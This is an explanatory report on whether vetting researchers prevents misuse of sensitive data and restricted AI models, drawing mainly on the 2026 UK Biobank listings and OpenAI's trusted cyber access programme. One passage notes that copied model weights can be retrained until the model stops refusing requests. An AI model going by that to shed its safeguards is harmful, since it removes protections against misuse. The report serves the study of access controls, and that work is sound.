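# Does vetting researchers prevent misuse of sensitive data and restricted AI models? The evidence

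## What vetting checks and what counts as misuse

Statistical offices, health databases, online platforms and AI developers hold data and models that researchers want to use but the public cannot access, such as tax records, genomes, logs of what people read online, and models that can find flaws in software. Most holders check outside researchers before granting them this privileged access. Vetting is the general name for these checks, whether they cover the researcher or the researcher's institution.

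Vetting assumes that data and model holders can predict how researchers will behave from who they are. There is some reason to question that assumption. In April 2026, sellers listed records from UK Biobank, a British store of health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, on a Chinese consumer marketplace, even though UK Biobank (2026) counts "all researchers are vetted" among its safeguards.

### Five things a holder can check

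The simplest check confirms that the applicant exists and is the person named on the form. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees British official statistics, proposed new rules for admitting researchers to government data in *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation that closed on 23 October 2026. The rules include steps to verify each applicant's identity. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, goes further with individuals who want its less restricted models for cybersecurity work. It asks for a government identity document and runs the kind of know-your-customer checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A verified name lets the holder of the data or model exclude someone and recognise them if they apply again, but it gives no direct information about their conduct.

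Affiliation means the applicant's employer or university. UK Biobank admits only researchers who belong to a recognised research organisation. The organisation must have a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. An affiliation suggests that somebody else has already judged the applicant competent and is supervising the work. It also means an institution can sign the data use agreement, the contract that sets out what an approved researcher and institution may do with the data. A university is a better party to that contract than a postdoc because it has more to lose and is easier to find. Under UK Biobank's agreement, the institution may not sell the data or pass them on, may use them only for the approved project, and must delete its copies when the project ends.

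Vetting also covers the project's purpose as stated by the applicant, which is the only item it checks that concerns the future. In Britain, researchers are accredited for five years at a time, but each project needs its own approval. Under the UK Statistics Authority's proposed criteria, a project must serve the public interest, and the data requested must be necessary and proportionate to it. A written purpose lets the holder reject unacceptable projects and later check what researchers did against what they proposed. UK Biobank staff, for example, compare publications with the approved application.

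Character and background checks look for signs of dishonesty, unreliability or outside pressure, such as convictions, past misconduct or heavy debts. Security programmes rely on these checks, but research data holders mostly do not. The British criteria for accrediting researchers include no character test, though researchers can later lose their accreditation for a relevant conviction or a dishonest application.

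Training is the only check that changes applicants rather than just selecting among them. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher* (2019) required either a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics or three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants also had to complete a course in safe data handling and sign a declaration. The 2026 proposal cuts the required experience to two years and keeps the course. Passing the course should show that a researcher knows the rules and has the skill to follow them.

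### Limits, monitoring and penalties

A holder can also use technical limits, which restrict what anyone can do, honest or not. Some of these limits apply to the data. De-identified data are records about individuals without names and other direct identifiers, though some people may still be recognisable. Ritchie and Green's *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* reserves "anonymised" for records that carry no reasonable risk of identification even if anyone may use them for any purpose. But the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions* uses "de-identified" to mean that identification is no longer reasonably likely.

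How much protection the weaker kind gives is disputed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute cites a Guardian investigation in which two data points could be enough to identify a participant in leaked UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replies that it knows of no participant who has been identified without their active cooperation.

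Other limits apply to where researchers work. In a secure research environment, researchers analyse data on a controlled computer system and cannot take copies away. Gordon (2026), in *How ADR UK trusted research environments keep data secure*, compares such a system to a reading library rather than a lending library. ADR UK, which she directs, gives researchers access to British administrative records through four of these environments. In a step called an output check, two members of staff check each table or graph for anything that might disclose a person's details before it leaves the environment.

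The nearest equivalent for an AI model is hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer decides which requests to refuse. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, works this way. Approved users have fewer requests refused, and the higher of the two tiers is open only to organisations. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables the access, and only for requests where it is turned on.

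Monitoring means watching what people do once they have access. ADR UK's environments keep audit trails of who opened which data and when. UK Biobank's platform contractor flags unusual downloads, but only after they have happened. Penalties come later still and range from loss of access to criminal prosecution. Ritchie (2021), in *Microdata Access and Privacy*, doubts that researchers think much about the legal penalties.

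These alternatives partly depend on vetting. A holder cannot punish someone it cannot identify, so an identity check may be worth having even if it does not predict misuse. Anyone monitoring a project also needs a written record of its purpose to spot departures from it. OpenAI seems to see its own checks this way. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, the company tells applicants that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards.

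### The Five Safes

Many data holders organise all these controls with a framework called the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to early 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a plan for a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. The plan grouped the necessary controls under projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 the framework had added a fifth heading, data, so that it could also describe files that anyone may download.

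| Element | Question for the holder | Controls that belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | How far can we trust the users? | Vetting of identity, affiliation, character and training |
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | Vetting of stated purpose |
| Safe settings | How much protection does the environment give? | Secure research environments, monitoring |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | De-identification |
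| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Output checks |

Vetting fills two of the five rows, and penalties have no row. Data holders vary greatly in how much they rely on vetting. Green and Ritchie treat each element as a matter of degree, which a holder can make stricter or looser. An open dataset has no controls on people, so all the protection must come from the data themselves. A secure facility can leave the data almost intact because its other controls are strict.

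Five Safes' *Case Studies and Metaphors* uses two cases to show how data holders require more of researchers when the setting is less secure. Epidemiologists who study hospital records inside a secure laboratory need only learn how to use the facility. If they want to download the records, they must work for an approved organisation and sign confidentiality agreements, and they get less detailed data, with a year of birth instead of a full date.

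Green and Ritchie write that the elements depend on each other. The chance that a user makes a mistake varies with the computer system, and how well the system works depends on how well its users understand it. A clean record at a well-run facility therefore does not show how much the checks on people contributed to it.

The Five Safes labels can also make controls sound stronger than they are. UK Biobank adopted the framework, but for the data it allowed researchers to download, "safe settings" meant a contract with strict security terms and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed publications. Both depended on researchers keeping their word, so UK Biobank still relied on having chosen trustworthy researchers.

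### Kinds of misuse

Misuse is any use outside the terms of access. Hacking by outsiders is a separate subject, because vetting applicants can't stop people who never apply.

UK Biobank sorts misuse mainly by which obligation the researcher broke: unlawful use such as sale or transfer, use outside the project's scope, failure to confirm deletion after the contract ends, and carelessness. Ritchie sorts it by state of mind, into mistakes, deliberate rule-breaking without malice, and malice. Both matter here, as does how much of the misuse already exists when the person applies, because an entry check can't find what doesn't exist yet.

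In a careless breach, the researcher breaks a rule by mistake. For example, a doctoral student might publish her analysis code online without noticing that the folder also contains three thousand patient records. If she had never learned the rule, an entry test could reveal that and a course could teach her, but no check could predict that she would forget it one day when she was tired.

Knowingly bending the rules for convenience is different, though it often seems just as harmless to the person doing it. For example, an economist who finds the secure system slow might photograph the screen and retype the figures at home. Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie, in *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, report that one controlled facility had three deliberate acts of misuse and about ten genuine mistakes over ten years and about six thousand visits. In the worst deliberate case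 they describe, a group of researchers used a flaw in the controls to download a dataset piece by piece over several months. They wanted the data on their own desktops and had no interest in identifying anyone.

The counts include only detected incidents, and the authors accept that malicious breaches could in theory have gone undiscovered. But if people usually break the rules for convenience, screening has little to detect, because they become irritated with a system after they have used it. Ritchie finds training effective against this sort of behaviour.

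Off-purpose use occurs when an approved person uses the data or model for something the holder did not approve. For example, a team with permission to study asthma might use the same records for a paper on income and intelligence. A project review can catch this if the applicants are candid about their plans, or if they ask for variables that an asthma study would not need. It cannot catch applicants who change their plans after approval, or who lie about their purpose but request data that fits the lie. Some off-purpose use may do no harm. UK Biobank notes that researchers sometimes stray into other work that would still count as health research in the public interest. With restricted AI models, whether a request is misuse can depend entirely on its purpose. Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test, but a request to probe a network for weaknesses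 can read the same whoever owns the network.

Most people think of misuse as malicious use or sale, such as an analyst in debt copying a file of hospital admissions and selling it to a marketing firm. Even within a small circle of authors, there is disagreement about whether vetting can do much to prevent this. Hafner and colleagues argue that if malicious users are a real threat, accreditation is at fault and should be improved, because it directly addresses whether users can be trusted. They add that it is easier to check that a researcher really has a social science degree and a university job than to speculate about how an intruder might match databases.

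That is true, but the check they describe detects only impostors. A dishonest economist with a real degree and post would pass it. A background check might turn up earlier offences, or the debt if it came before the application. It cannot predict a first offence by someone whose troubles began in the second year of the project. Green and Ritchie themselves classify the likelihood that an authorised user will sell market-sensitive information as unknowable.

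The last case is an outsider who gets in through an approved researcher's account or with false credentials. For example, a dismissed technician whom no holder would admit might apply in a former colleague's name or log in with that colleague's password. An identity check at entry is the right tool against the false application, but it can't stop the technician from using the colleague's account, because the colleague passed the check months ago.

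A check at each login helps in that case. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists a hardware security key among the requirements for individual members. A key makes a password harder to share, although a willing colleague can hand over the key too. If the technician steals the login by breaking into the colleague's computer, the case is closer to hacking.

### What a holder can take back

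The harm from admitting the wrong person depends heavily on what the holder hands over. Anyone who has a file can copy it without the original holder seeing. A data use agreement can require deletion, but the holder must then either take the researcher's word or send an auditor. From 2012 until 2024, UK Biobank let researchers download data, and about 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Many may have deleted them and neglected the paperwork, but UK Biobank can't tell from a distance.

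Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are also stored as a file that can be copied. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't log its use or shut it off. They can also train it further until it stops refusing requests. UK Biobank's oversight committee warns that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce those records when prompted, in which case anyone with a copy of the weights could also obtain the data.

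Hosted access is different because the researcher never holds the data or model, so the provider can withdraw access. UK Biobank suspended its analysis platform for every user on 23 April 2026, but researchers kept the files they had downloaded in earlier years. OpenAI can restrict individual members. Those who do not meet its security requirements keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access, Biometric Update reports. A researcher who loses access still keeps anything that left the system beforehand, including any attack code the model has already written.

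## How one could tell whether vetting works

"Vetting works" can mean that vetting predicts how researchers will behave, that it makes them behave better, or that it reduces the total harm from misuse. One of these can be true even if the others are false.

To show that vetting predicts conduct, a holder would have to compare how often people the check flagged and people it passed misused the data, given the same access for the same length of time. If the flagged group misused it more often, the check has some predictive value.

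Vetting can also change how people behave, even if it doesn't predict who will misuse access. A researcher who has signed an undertaking may take more care, and someone who plans to sell the data may give up if asked for a passport. Testing this requires comparing people who were vetted with similar people who were not. *In defence of Scientific Use Files* (Magder, Ritchie and colleagues, 2025) discusses the evidence for datasets that researchers download under licence. Magder, Ritchie and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people behaved better after making a commitment, but they know of almost no evidence about researchers who use these files. They believe that researchers mean well and are sometimes careless, but admit that their evidence for this is largely anecdotal.

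To test the claim about total harm, one would compare the damage from all misuse in a system with vetting to the damage from all misuse in the same system without it. Of the three claims, this one matters most to the people whose records are in the database, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A check might identify dishonest applicants accurately and still do little to reduce harm if most of the harm comes from honest people's mistakes, or if the people it refuses get in with a colleague's password.

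### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that 28,582 people apply for access and 30 of them would misuse it. Suppose also that the check catches 60% of would-be misusers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The first number is how many researchers UK Biobank emailed when it suspended its platform, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

The check stops 18 of the 30 and lets in the other 12. It also refuses 2% of the 28,552 honest applicants, which is about 571 people. So 589 people fail the check, and only 18 of them, about 3%, would have misused the data. That share is the check's positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate *b* (the share of applicants who would misuse access), the catch rate *c* and the false-flag rate *f*:

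positive predictive value = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The next table keeps the same check and changes only the number of would-be misusers.

| Would-be misusers among 28,582 | Base rate | Misusers stopped | Honest people refused | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | about 2 | 572 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 18 | 571 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 180 | 566 | 24% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 1,800 | 512 | 78% |

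When misuse is rare, the positive predictive value is roughly the base rate multiplied by *c*/*f*, and *c*/*f* here is 30. A flag therefore makes an applicant about 30 times as likely to be a misuser as before, but the probability is still small. Catching all 30 misusers would raise it only to 5%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 24%. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of the same problem, reported by CBS News, in which a test that caught eight of ten spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees.

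A check with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. The one in the example prevents 60% of the misuse, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what the holder does about a flag. Calling each flagged applicant's head of department would take 589 calls, whereas refusing everyone flagged would stop 571 honest people from doing their research in order to keep out 18 who would misuse their access.

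### What a clean record can hide

A holder sees only the misuse that somebody discovers, so

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

A facility can record less misuse than another even when more occurs there, because it detects a smaller share. Suppose one facility watches its researchers closely and discovers 80% of misuse, while another sends out files and discovers 5%. If 1% of researchers at the first and 4% at the second misuse the data in a given year, the first records a rate of 0.8% and the second 0.2%.

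Medical researchers have the same trouble with side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that researchers who actively look for side effects find substantially more than those who wait for reports. Regulators advise drug companies against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

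Data holders often have little evidence of misuse except voluntary reports. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, for example, lists 38 violations in 42,292 approved requests for genomic data, under rules that require researchers to report their own violations. UK Biobank learned of the 2026 listings from an anonymous email. An independent expert who reviewed the incident for its oversight committee wrote that UK Biobank might not otherwise have found out, since its own searches for exposed data had missed every listing. Magder and colleagues think a researcher who used data for a slightly different purpose from the approved one would probably go unnoticed, whether they had downloaded the file or were working in a secure research environment.

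Even with perfect detection, a record of no incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. If each researcher independently has a chance *p* of misusing the data, the chance that all *n* behave is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* people have caused no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* quotes it from a 1983 paper by Hanley.

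A holder that has admitted 300 researchers without trouble can therefore rule out a misuse rate much above 1%. It can't rule out 0.5%, which would produce a clean record more than one time in five. If the holder would have discovered only a tenth of any misuse, the limit rises to 30/*n*, so 300 clean records are compatible with misuse by 10% of researchers. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

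Rates also depend on whether one counts researchers, projects or institutions. UK Biobank confirmed that three listings offered its data. That is one listing for every 9,500 or so researchers on its mailing list, every 1,300 projects that had downloaded data, or every 500 institutions that had done so. Even the number of researchers is uncertain. On one web page, UK Biobank says that over 22,000 researchers are using its data, and on another it says that over 30,000 have been approved to apply.

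Counting violations per request makes misuse look rarer when people make many requests. If each researcher makes ten, one violation per 1,000 requests could mean that one researcher in 100 has broken the rules. Incidents are also hard to count. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists as one case a dataset that wrongly included someone who had withdrawn from the study, although 49 approved users had downloaded it. It is probably most sensible to count violations per project when vetting checks the stated purpose, and per person-year of access when it checks people, because someone who has had the data for ten years has had more chances to break a rule than someone who joined last month.

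### Comparing vetting with a technical limit

Suppose a holder with no controls would have 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are malicious and the rest are careless breaches or rule-bending for convenience. If vetting stops 60% of the malicious incidents and none of the others, it prevents 60 incidents, or 6% of the total. A technical limit that stops 70% of incidents of every kind would prevent 700.

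Counting incidents equally gives a spreadsheet left on a shared drive the same weight as the sale of half a million health records, so it makes sense to weight incidents by harm. But no weighting can put vetting ahead here, because the technical limit also stops more of the malicious incidents (70%, compared with 60% for vetting). The ranking can change only if the limit works less well against people trying to get around it.

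That is a realistic worry. UK Biobank had blocked researchers from downloading participants' records from its platform but still let them download their results, and it believes the people behind the listings modified the records before exporting them. Suppose instead that the technical limit still stops 700 incidents but only 20 of the 100 malicious ones.

| Harm of a malicious incident (careless incident = 1) | Harm removed by vetting | Harm removed by a limit that stops 70% of every kind | Harm removed by a limit that stops 70% overall but 20% of malicious incidents |
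|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 70% | 70% |
| 17 | 39% | 70% | 39% |
| 100 | 55% | 70% | 25% |

Vetting is better than the weaker technical limit if a malicious incident does more than 17 times the harm of a careless one. People who disagree about which control to choose may be disagreeing about that ratio, or about how well the technical limit stops a determined person.

Most holders use both kinds of control, so the useful measure of vetting is how many more incidents it prevents. If a limit already stops 70% of incidents of every kind, only 30 of the 100 malicious incidents get past it. Vetting would then prevent 18 incidents rather than 60, assuming the two controls fail independently.

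### Why existing records are hard to use

Nobody knows the real values of the 60% and 2% in these examples, and holders can't work them out from their own files. A holder with perfect monitoring would eventually discover the 12 misusers it had admitted, but it couldn't tell whether it had turned away 18 others or none, because it never sees how refused applicants would have behaved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a decision process come from that process's own past decisions.

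Vetting also nearly always comes with other controls. Magder and colleagues give user numbers for a study that the UK Data Service, a national archive, distributes in three versions. Between 2020 and 2025, the standard download had 17,295 users, a more detailed download had 1,738, and the most detailed version had 216. Users of the standard download had to register themselves and their project. Users of the most detailed version needed accreditation and compulsory training, and they worked in a monitored environment where staff checked their outputs. If they turned out to behave better, the reason could be the vetting, the training or the monitoring. Data holders deliberately use strict vetting and tightly controlled environments for the same sensitive data, so a simple comparison between versions can't separate their effects.

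Published cases are also a poor sample of misuse. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that organisations had broken data-sharing agreements with NHS Digital, the body that then managed much of England's health data. NHS Digital could refer personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator. The regulator could not tell The BMJ, a medical journal, whether NHS Digital had ever referred any organisation for breaking such an agreement. Its website showed no enforcement against any of them, so a count of published penalties would have been zero despite the breaches. Sensational cases, by contrast, can get heavy coverage. UK Biobank's press office logged more than 80 pieces in the eight days after the government announced the listings. Press reports therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that is malicious and understate the amount of ordinary carelessness.

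### Studies that could settle it

Random audits would help most with detection. A holder would choose approved researchers by lottery, inspect their logs and computers, and compare the findings with what it already knew. It could then estimate how common misuse is and how much of it normally gets detected, at least for misuse that leaves traces. Magder and colleagues report that data services have the right to randomly check the computers of researchers who download files, but usually don't. UK Biobank's oversight committee has recommended auditing whether institutions deleted their old files. Those audits would be "risk-based", which is sensible for finding offenders but can't show how common they are. Random audits also have to be large. If one researcher in 1,000 misuses the data, a holder must audit about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one who does.

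A holder could test a new check directly by introducing it at some institutions a year before others, in random order, with everything else unchanged. Rare misuse also makes this hard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one misuser in 1,000 to 0.4 in 1,000, a simple comparison needs about 30,000 people in each group, more than UK Biobank's whole mailing list. Common mistakes are far more practical to study, because about 2,300 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of people making them. A trial of training could therefore be feasible even where a trial of character checks is not.

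A holder could learn how refused applicants would have behaved by scoring everyone, admitting a randomly chosen group regardless of score, and monitoring those it would otherwise have refused. Few holders would risk this with real health records, but some might with less sensitive data or under close supervision.

Another design is to put the same vetted people under different technical limits. If their misuse falls when the limits tighten, the tighter limits caused the drop, because the people are the same. UK Biobank came close to running this test by accident in August 2024, when it extended its block on downloads to researchers it had already approved. But around 3,000 existing projects kept the files they had already downloaded, and UK Biobank introduced compulsory training during the same months. The audit logs it is now reviewing go back only to mid-2024. Its report gives no rate of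 misuse before or after the change, and a comparison would be hard to interpret because so much changed at once.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of vetting itself. The nearest study, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom a hospital had caught opening the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital sent a warning to 219 of them on the day of the incident and sent nothing to the other 225. Between January and July 2018, 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

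The trial was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The trial tested monitoring and a quick response. All 444 people had already passed whatever checks the hospital made before giving them access, and those checks had not stopped them from opening other people's records. The trial also shows that a controlled study of people with access to sensitive data is possible when the misuse is common and software can detect it.

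### Planning for the worst case or from the evidence

Without such studies, holders have to decide how seriously to take kinds of misuse they have never seen. In research on statistical disclosure control, the methods that keep published data from revealing individuals, the custom is to plan for an "intruder", a skilled person who has the data and tries to identify someone in them. *Evidence-based, context-sensitive, user-centred, risk-managed SDC planning* (Hafner, Lenz and colleagues, 2015), which Ritchie co-wrote, argues against the custom but credits it with two advantages. It lets researchers test different protections against the same threat, and a file that can withstand an expert should also withstand a member of the public who finds it on a disc left on a train.

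Hafner and colleagues object that approved researchers do not behave like intruders. They found no verified case of a researcher re-identifying people for gain in the way intruder scenarios assume. Known breaches come overwhelmingly from mistakes and from researchers bending rules for convenience. They would rather plan around an "idiot", meaning someone who doesn't know the rules or makes poor decisions, and treat intruders as an extreme case.

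They also think that officials have an incentive to focus on the worst case, because many people each gain a little from good research, while one official takes the blame for a leak. They have repeatedly asked government audiences whether the default should be to release data unless it is shown to be unsafe, or to withhold it unless it is shown to be safe. Audiences of data professionals favour release by eight or nine to one, but give almost the opposite answer when asked what their own organisations do.

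Withholding data harms research in ways that are easy to overlook. Magder and colleagues report that research use fell dramatically when data producers stopped offering datasets for download and made them available only in secure environments. Applications for access can take years, and some environments bar students for lack of experience. After UK Biobank closed its platform, researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and threatened project milestones. UK Biobank's oversight committee accepts the need for balance but still wants "minimal tolerance for risk" in data security.

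The evidence-based side, though, can rely only on detected cases. Hafner and colleagues had heard second-hand of two deliberate re-identifications but could not confirm either. They also argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a deliberate breach without data on how many people have the motive, skill and outside information to commit one. That is a fair criticism of the precise risk scores that worst-case planners produce, but the same lack of data makes the absence of known cases less reassuring.

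The UK Biobank listings don't refute the narrow claim about re-identification, since nobody is known to have identified a participant from the data on offer. But somebody did try to sell the data, and a holder that had planned only for careless researchers would have been unprepared. In *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, Green and Ritchie blame the recent controversies on a research culture that encourages widespread sharing, not on a few "bad apples". The known cases may also not be the only ones. In Health Tech World's *UK private health records advertised for sale on Alibaba, government confirms*, Ritchie says he expects that there is much more information on the dark web.

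Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an upper limit such as 3/*n* can lead to bad decisions if people treat it as the best estimate. They prefer to combine a clean record with whatever else is known. Suppose a new facility has had 300 researchers and no incidents. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 1%. If similar facilities have seen about one misuser in 2,000, and the planner gives that experience the weight of 2,000 people, adding the new facility's 300 clean records gives a best estimate of about one in 2,300. Planning for that rate is more sensible than planning for 1%, provided that the other facilities would have noticed their misusers.

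Facilities being compared also have to hold similar material. Hafner and colleagues cite a review that put the commercial value of the British statistical office's business data at close to nothing, because better information was available elsewhere. If such data are rarely misused, that is weak evidence about how often people would misuse health records that someone might buy, or an AI model that can find flaws in software. The case for planning around the worst outcome is stronger for those records and models, because one malicious user could do far more harm than many careless ones. When facility managers worry about researchers determined enough to break the system, Hafner and colleagues ask why such people have access at all. That answer relies on vetting to keep them out, and nobody has measured how many of them vetting catches.

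## Identity: is the approved person the one using the account?

A data holder has to establish who an applicant is, and then make sure that only that person uses the access. It does the first once, usually with documents or confirmation from an employer. The second, called authentication, happens at every login and may require only a password.

In two of the three UK Biobank listings of April 2026, the hospitals involved blamed a person UK Biobank had never approved, who had used a colleague's login.

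### What UK Biobank checks at entry

In 2026, UK Biobank requires applicants to be "bona fide" researchers who want the data for health research in the public interest. Universities, charities, governments and companies may apply. Once the institution is approved, UK Biobank's access team carries out background checks on each researcher. Software also screens every institution and individual against sanctions lists. The background checks seem to cover eligibility, mainly whether the person belongs to a recognised research organisation, rather than debts or convictions.

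The institution must then sign UK Biobank's non-negotiable data use agreement before anyone on the project gets data. Since late 2024, researchers have also had to complete training before using the analysis platform.

From then on, UK Biobank depends mostly on institutions to tell it who is using the data. Each institution files a yearly report verifying that everyone with access is registered. UK Biobank staff also compare the author names on publications with the list of registered researchers and ask for an explanation if they don't match.

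The oversight committee that investigated the listings calls the yearly declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. That seems generous, because a yearly declaration can't reveal that somebody borrowed a login for an afternoon, and the person who signs it may not know. Comparing authors works only if the unregistered person publishes something, and someone who wants to sell the data has no reason to publish.

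UK Biobank vets a researcher's registration, but the researcher also needs a separate account to open the data. DNAnexus' *Accessing the Research Analysis Platform*, a guide from the company that runs the platform, tells researchers to create a platform account and then link it to their UK Biobank registration. The two can have different usernames and email addresses. If the institution has set up single sign-on, researchers log in through their employer's system instead. The link shows which registered researcher an account belongs to, but not who is using it.

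### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous email alerted UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba where people sell to each other. Over the next three days, staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer records about individual participants. The data were not on Xianyu, which can't distribute files, so a seller would have had to deliver them another way, such as through a cloud drive.

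Staff could trace the records because the coded identifiers in them matched the ones UK Biobank had issued to particular projects. A match identifies the project that received the data, but not the person who took them.

The listing in the original email offered tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes from their health records. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, got screenshots from the seller and traced them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. UK Biobank wrote to the project's principal investigator, who replied that a postgraduate had admitted to taking the data. The postgraduate was not registered on the project and had used the credentials of a colleague who was.

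Another listing was too vague to trace from its text, so UK Biobank had a contractor obtain a sample of the data. The sample matched an approved project at Tongji Hospital. The principal investigator there said that a temporary employee, who was not registered either, had accessed the platform through a registered researcher's account, exported data and offered them for sale. The hospital reported inspecting the employee's storage devices and finding no other UK Biobank data. At the time, the platform had no output check that might have stopped the export.

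The remaining listing is harder to explain. It advertised code for extracting protein measurements and included a screenshot of a table. The identifiers in the screenshot belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was collaborating with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing investigator contacted the seller, looked at the dataset on offer and told UK Biobank that it was not the one the Beijing project had received. UK Biobank analysed a copy and found that it had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital with three collaborating institutions.

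The advertisement therefore showed identifiers from one project, while the dataset itself came from another. The seller may have gathered material from several sources, but that is a guess. In its report of 1 June 2026, the committee had no clear explanation for the screenshot and did not identify who exported the data.

A fourth report arrived on 25 April, after the story had become public. Another anonymous researcher alleged that MUMDATA, a Chinese medical data analysis and training business, was using participants' records without authorisation, and enclosed chat records and a sample dataset. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the sample to any project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University and asked the university how the business came to use the data. In June it was still investigating whether MUMDATA had handled or redistributed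 records beyond those in the training materials.

### Whom the first public accounts blamed

The British government announced the incident on 23 April, nine days after the email. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, blamed the approved institutions. He called it "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation" in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). He said the three institutions had probably downloaded the datasets themselves, although nobody yet knew how the data had reached the marketplace.

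UK Biobank's chief executive gave participants a similar impression in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*. He wrote that the data on sale had been made available to researchers at three academic institutions, and that those institutions and "the individuals involved" had lost their access. In a Lords debate on 28 April, the science minister, Lord Vallance, named the Second Xiangya, China-Japan Union and Beijing Chao-Yang hospitals as responsible for the leak (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 28th April 2026*, 2026).

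The committee's report only partly supports Murray's description. The accounts did belong to accredited researchers, but in two of the three instances the description apparently doesn't fit the people who used them. The list of hospitals also matches the later evidence poorly. Two of the three named hospitals were connected with the unexplained listing, whose dataset turned out to have gone to the Shanghai project. Tongji was not on the list, although the investigator confirmed that an outsider had used a registered account there.

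In its published questions and answers about the June report, UK Biobank still refers to "the researchers who did this" and says it has banned the individuals responsible, although in two of the three cases it had never given those individuals access.

The hospitals still share the blame, because their agreements made them responsible for keeping the data secure and people outside the projects could evidently get hold of a login. But whether vetting failed depends on who exported the data. If approved researchers did it, UK Biobank vetted them and failed to predict what they would do, whereas a student using a colleague's account would never have been vetted.

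Checking the student might not have helped. A postgraduate working at a hospital with an approved project would probably have met the eligibility rules, and could then have exported the same files from a properly registered account. Registration would have required training and put the student's own name on the export, and either might have deterred the student. The case shows that people can get around the entry check, but it is weak evidence about whether the check can tell honest applicants from dishonest ones.

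Borrowed accounts also put a ceiling on what better vetting can achieve. Suppose that a share *s* of would-be misusers work through somebody else's account, and that vetting catches a share *c* of those who apply in their own name. Then

share of would-be misusers stopped = *c* × (1 − *s*)

If *c* is 60% and half of would-be misusers borrow an account, vetting stops 30% of them. Perfect vetting would raise that to only 50%. Halving the borrowing instead would raise it to 45% and may be much easier. Nobody knows the real value of *s*. The three listings are too few to estimate it, and they include only people who got past the checks and then advertised what they had taken.

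### What nobody has verified

UK Biobank's oversight committee warns that this account relies heavily on what the hospitals and their principal investigators said, which it had limited opportunity to check independently. The committee does not know who the sellers were, what motivated them or who would have profited, and it expects its understanding may change.

The hospitals had some reason to slant their explanations, because a student or temporary worker acting alone is a less embarrassing culprit than a senior researcher with an approved project. But the investigators were admitting that someone unregistered had used the data, which is itself a breach, and both hospitals were banned anyway. Both explanations are plausible, and their similarity may reflect a common habit of sharing logins, but the hospitals are the only source for them.

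The reports also leave out how the borrowers got access. The colleague at the Second Xiangya Hospital may have lent the password, or the postgraduate may have found it on a note beside the computer. The committee writes that the Tongji employee gained "unauthorised access", which could mean either. Whether stronger authentication would have helped depends on how they got in.

The platform's audit logs record what an account did, though UK Biobank warns that they may be incomplete. If they also record the location or device, they might support the hospitals' version, for example by showing a login from a computer the account's owner had never used. But if the two people shared an office computer, the logs would probably look the same whichever of them used it.

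### Applicants with false credentials

In a borrowed-account case, the vetted researcher is real, but someone else uses the access. An applicant may also use a false identity, which an entry check is more likely to catch.

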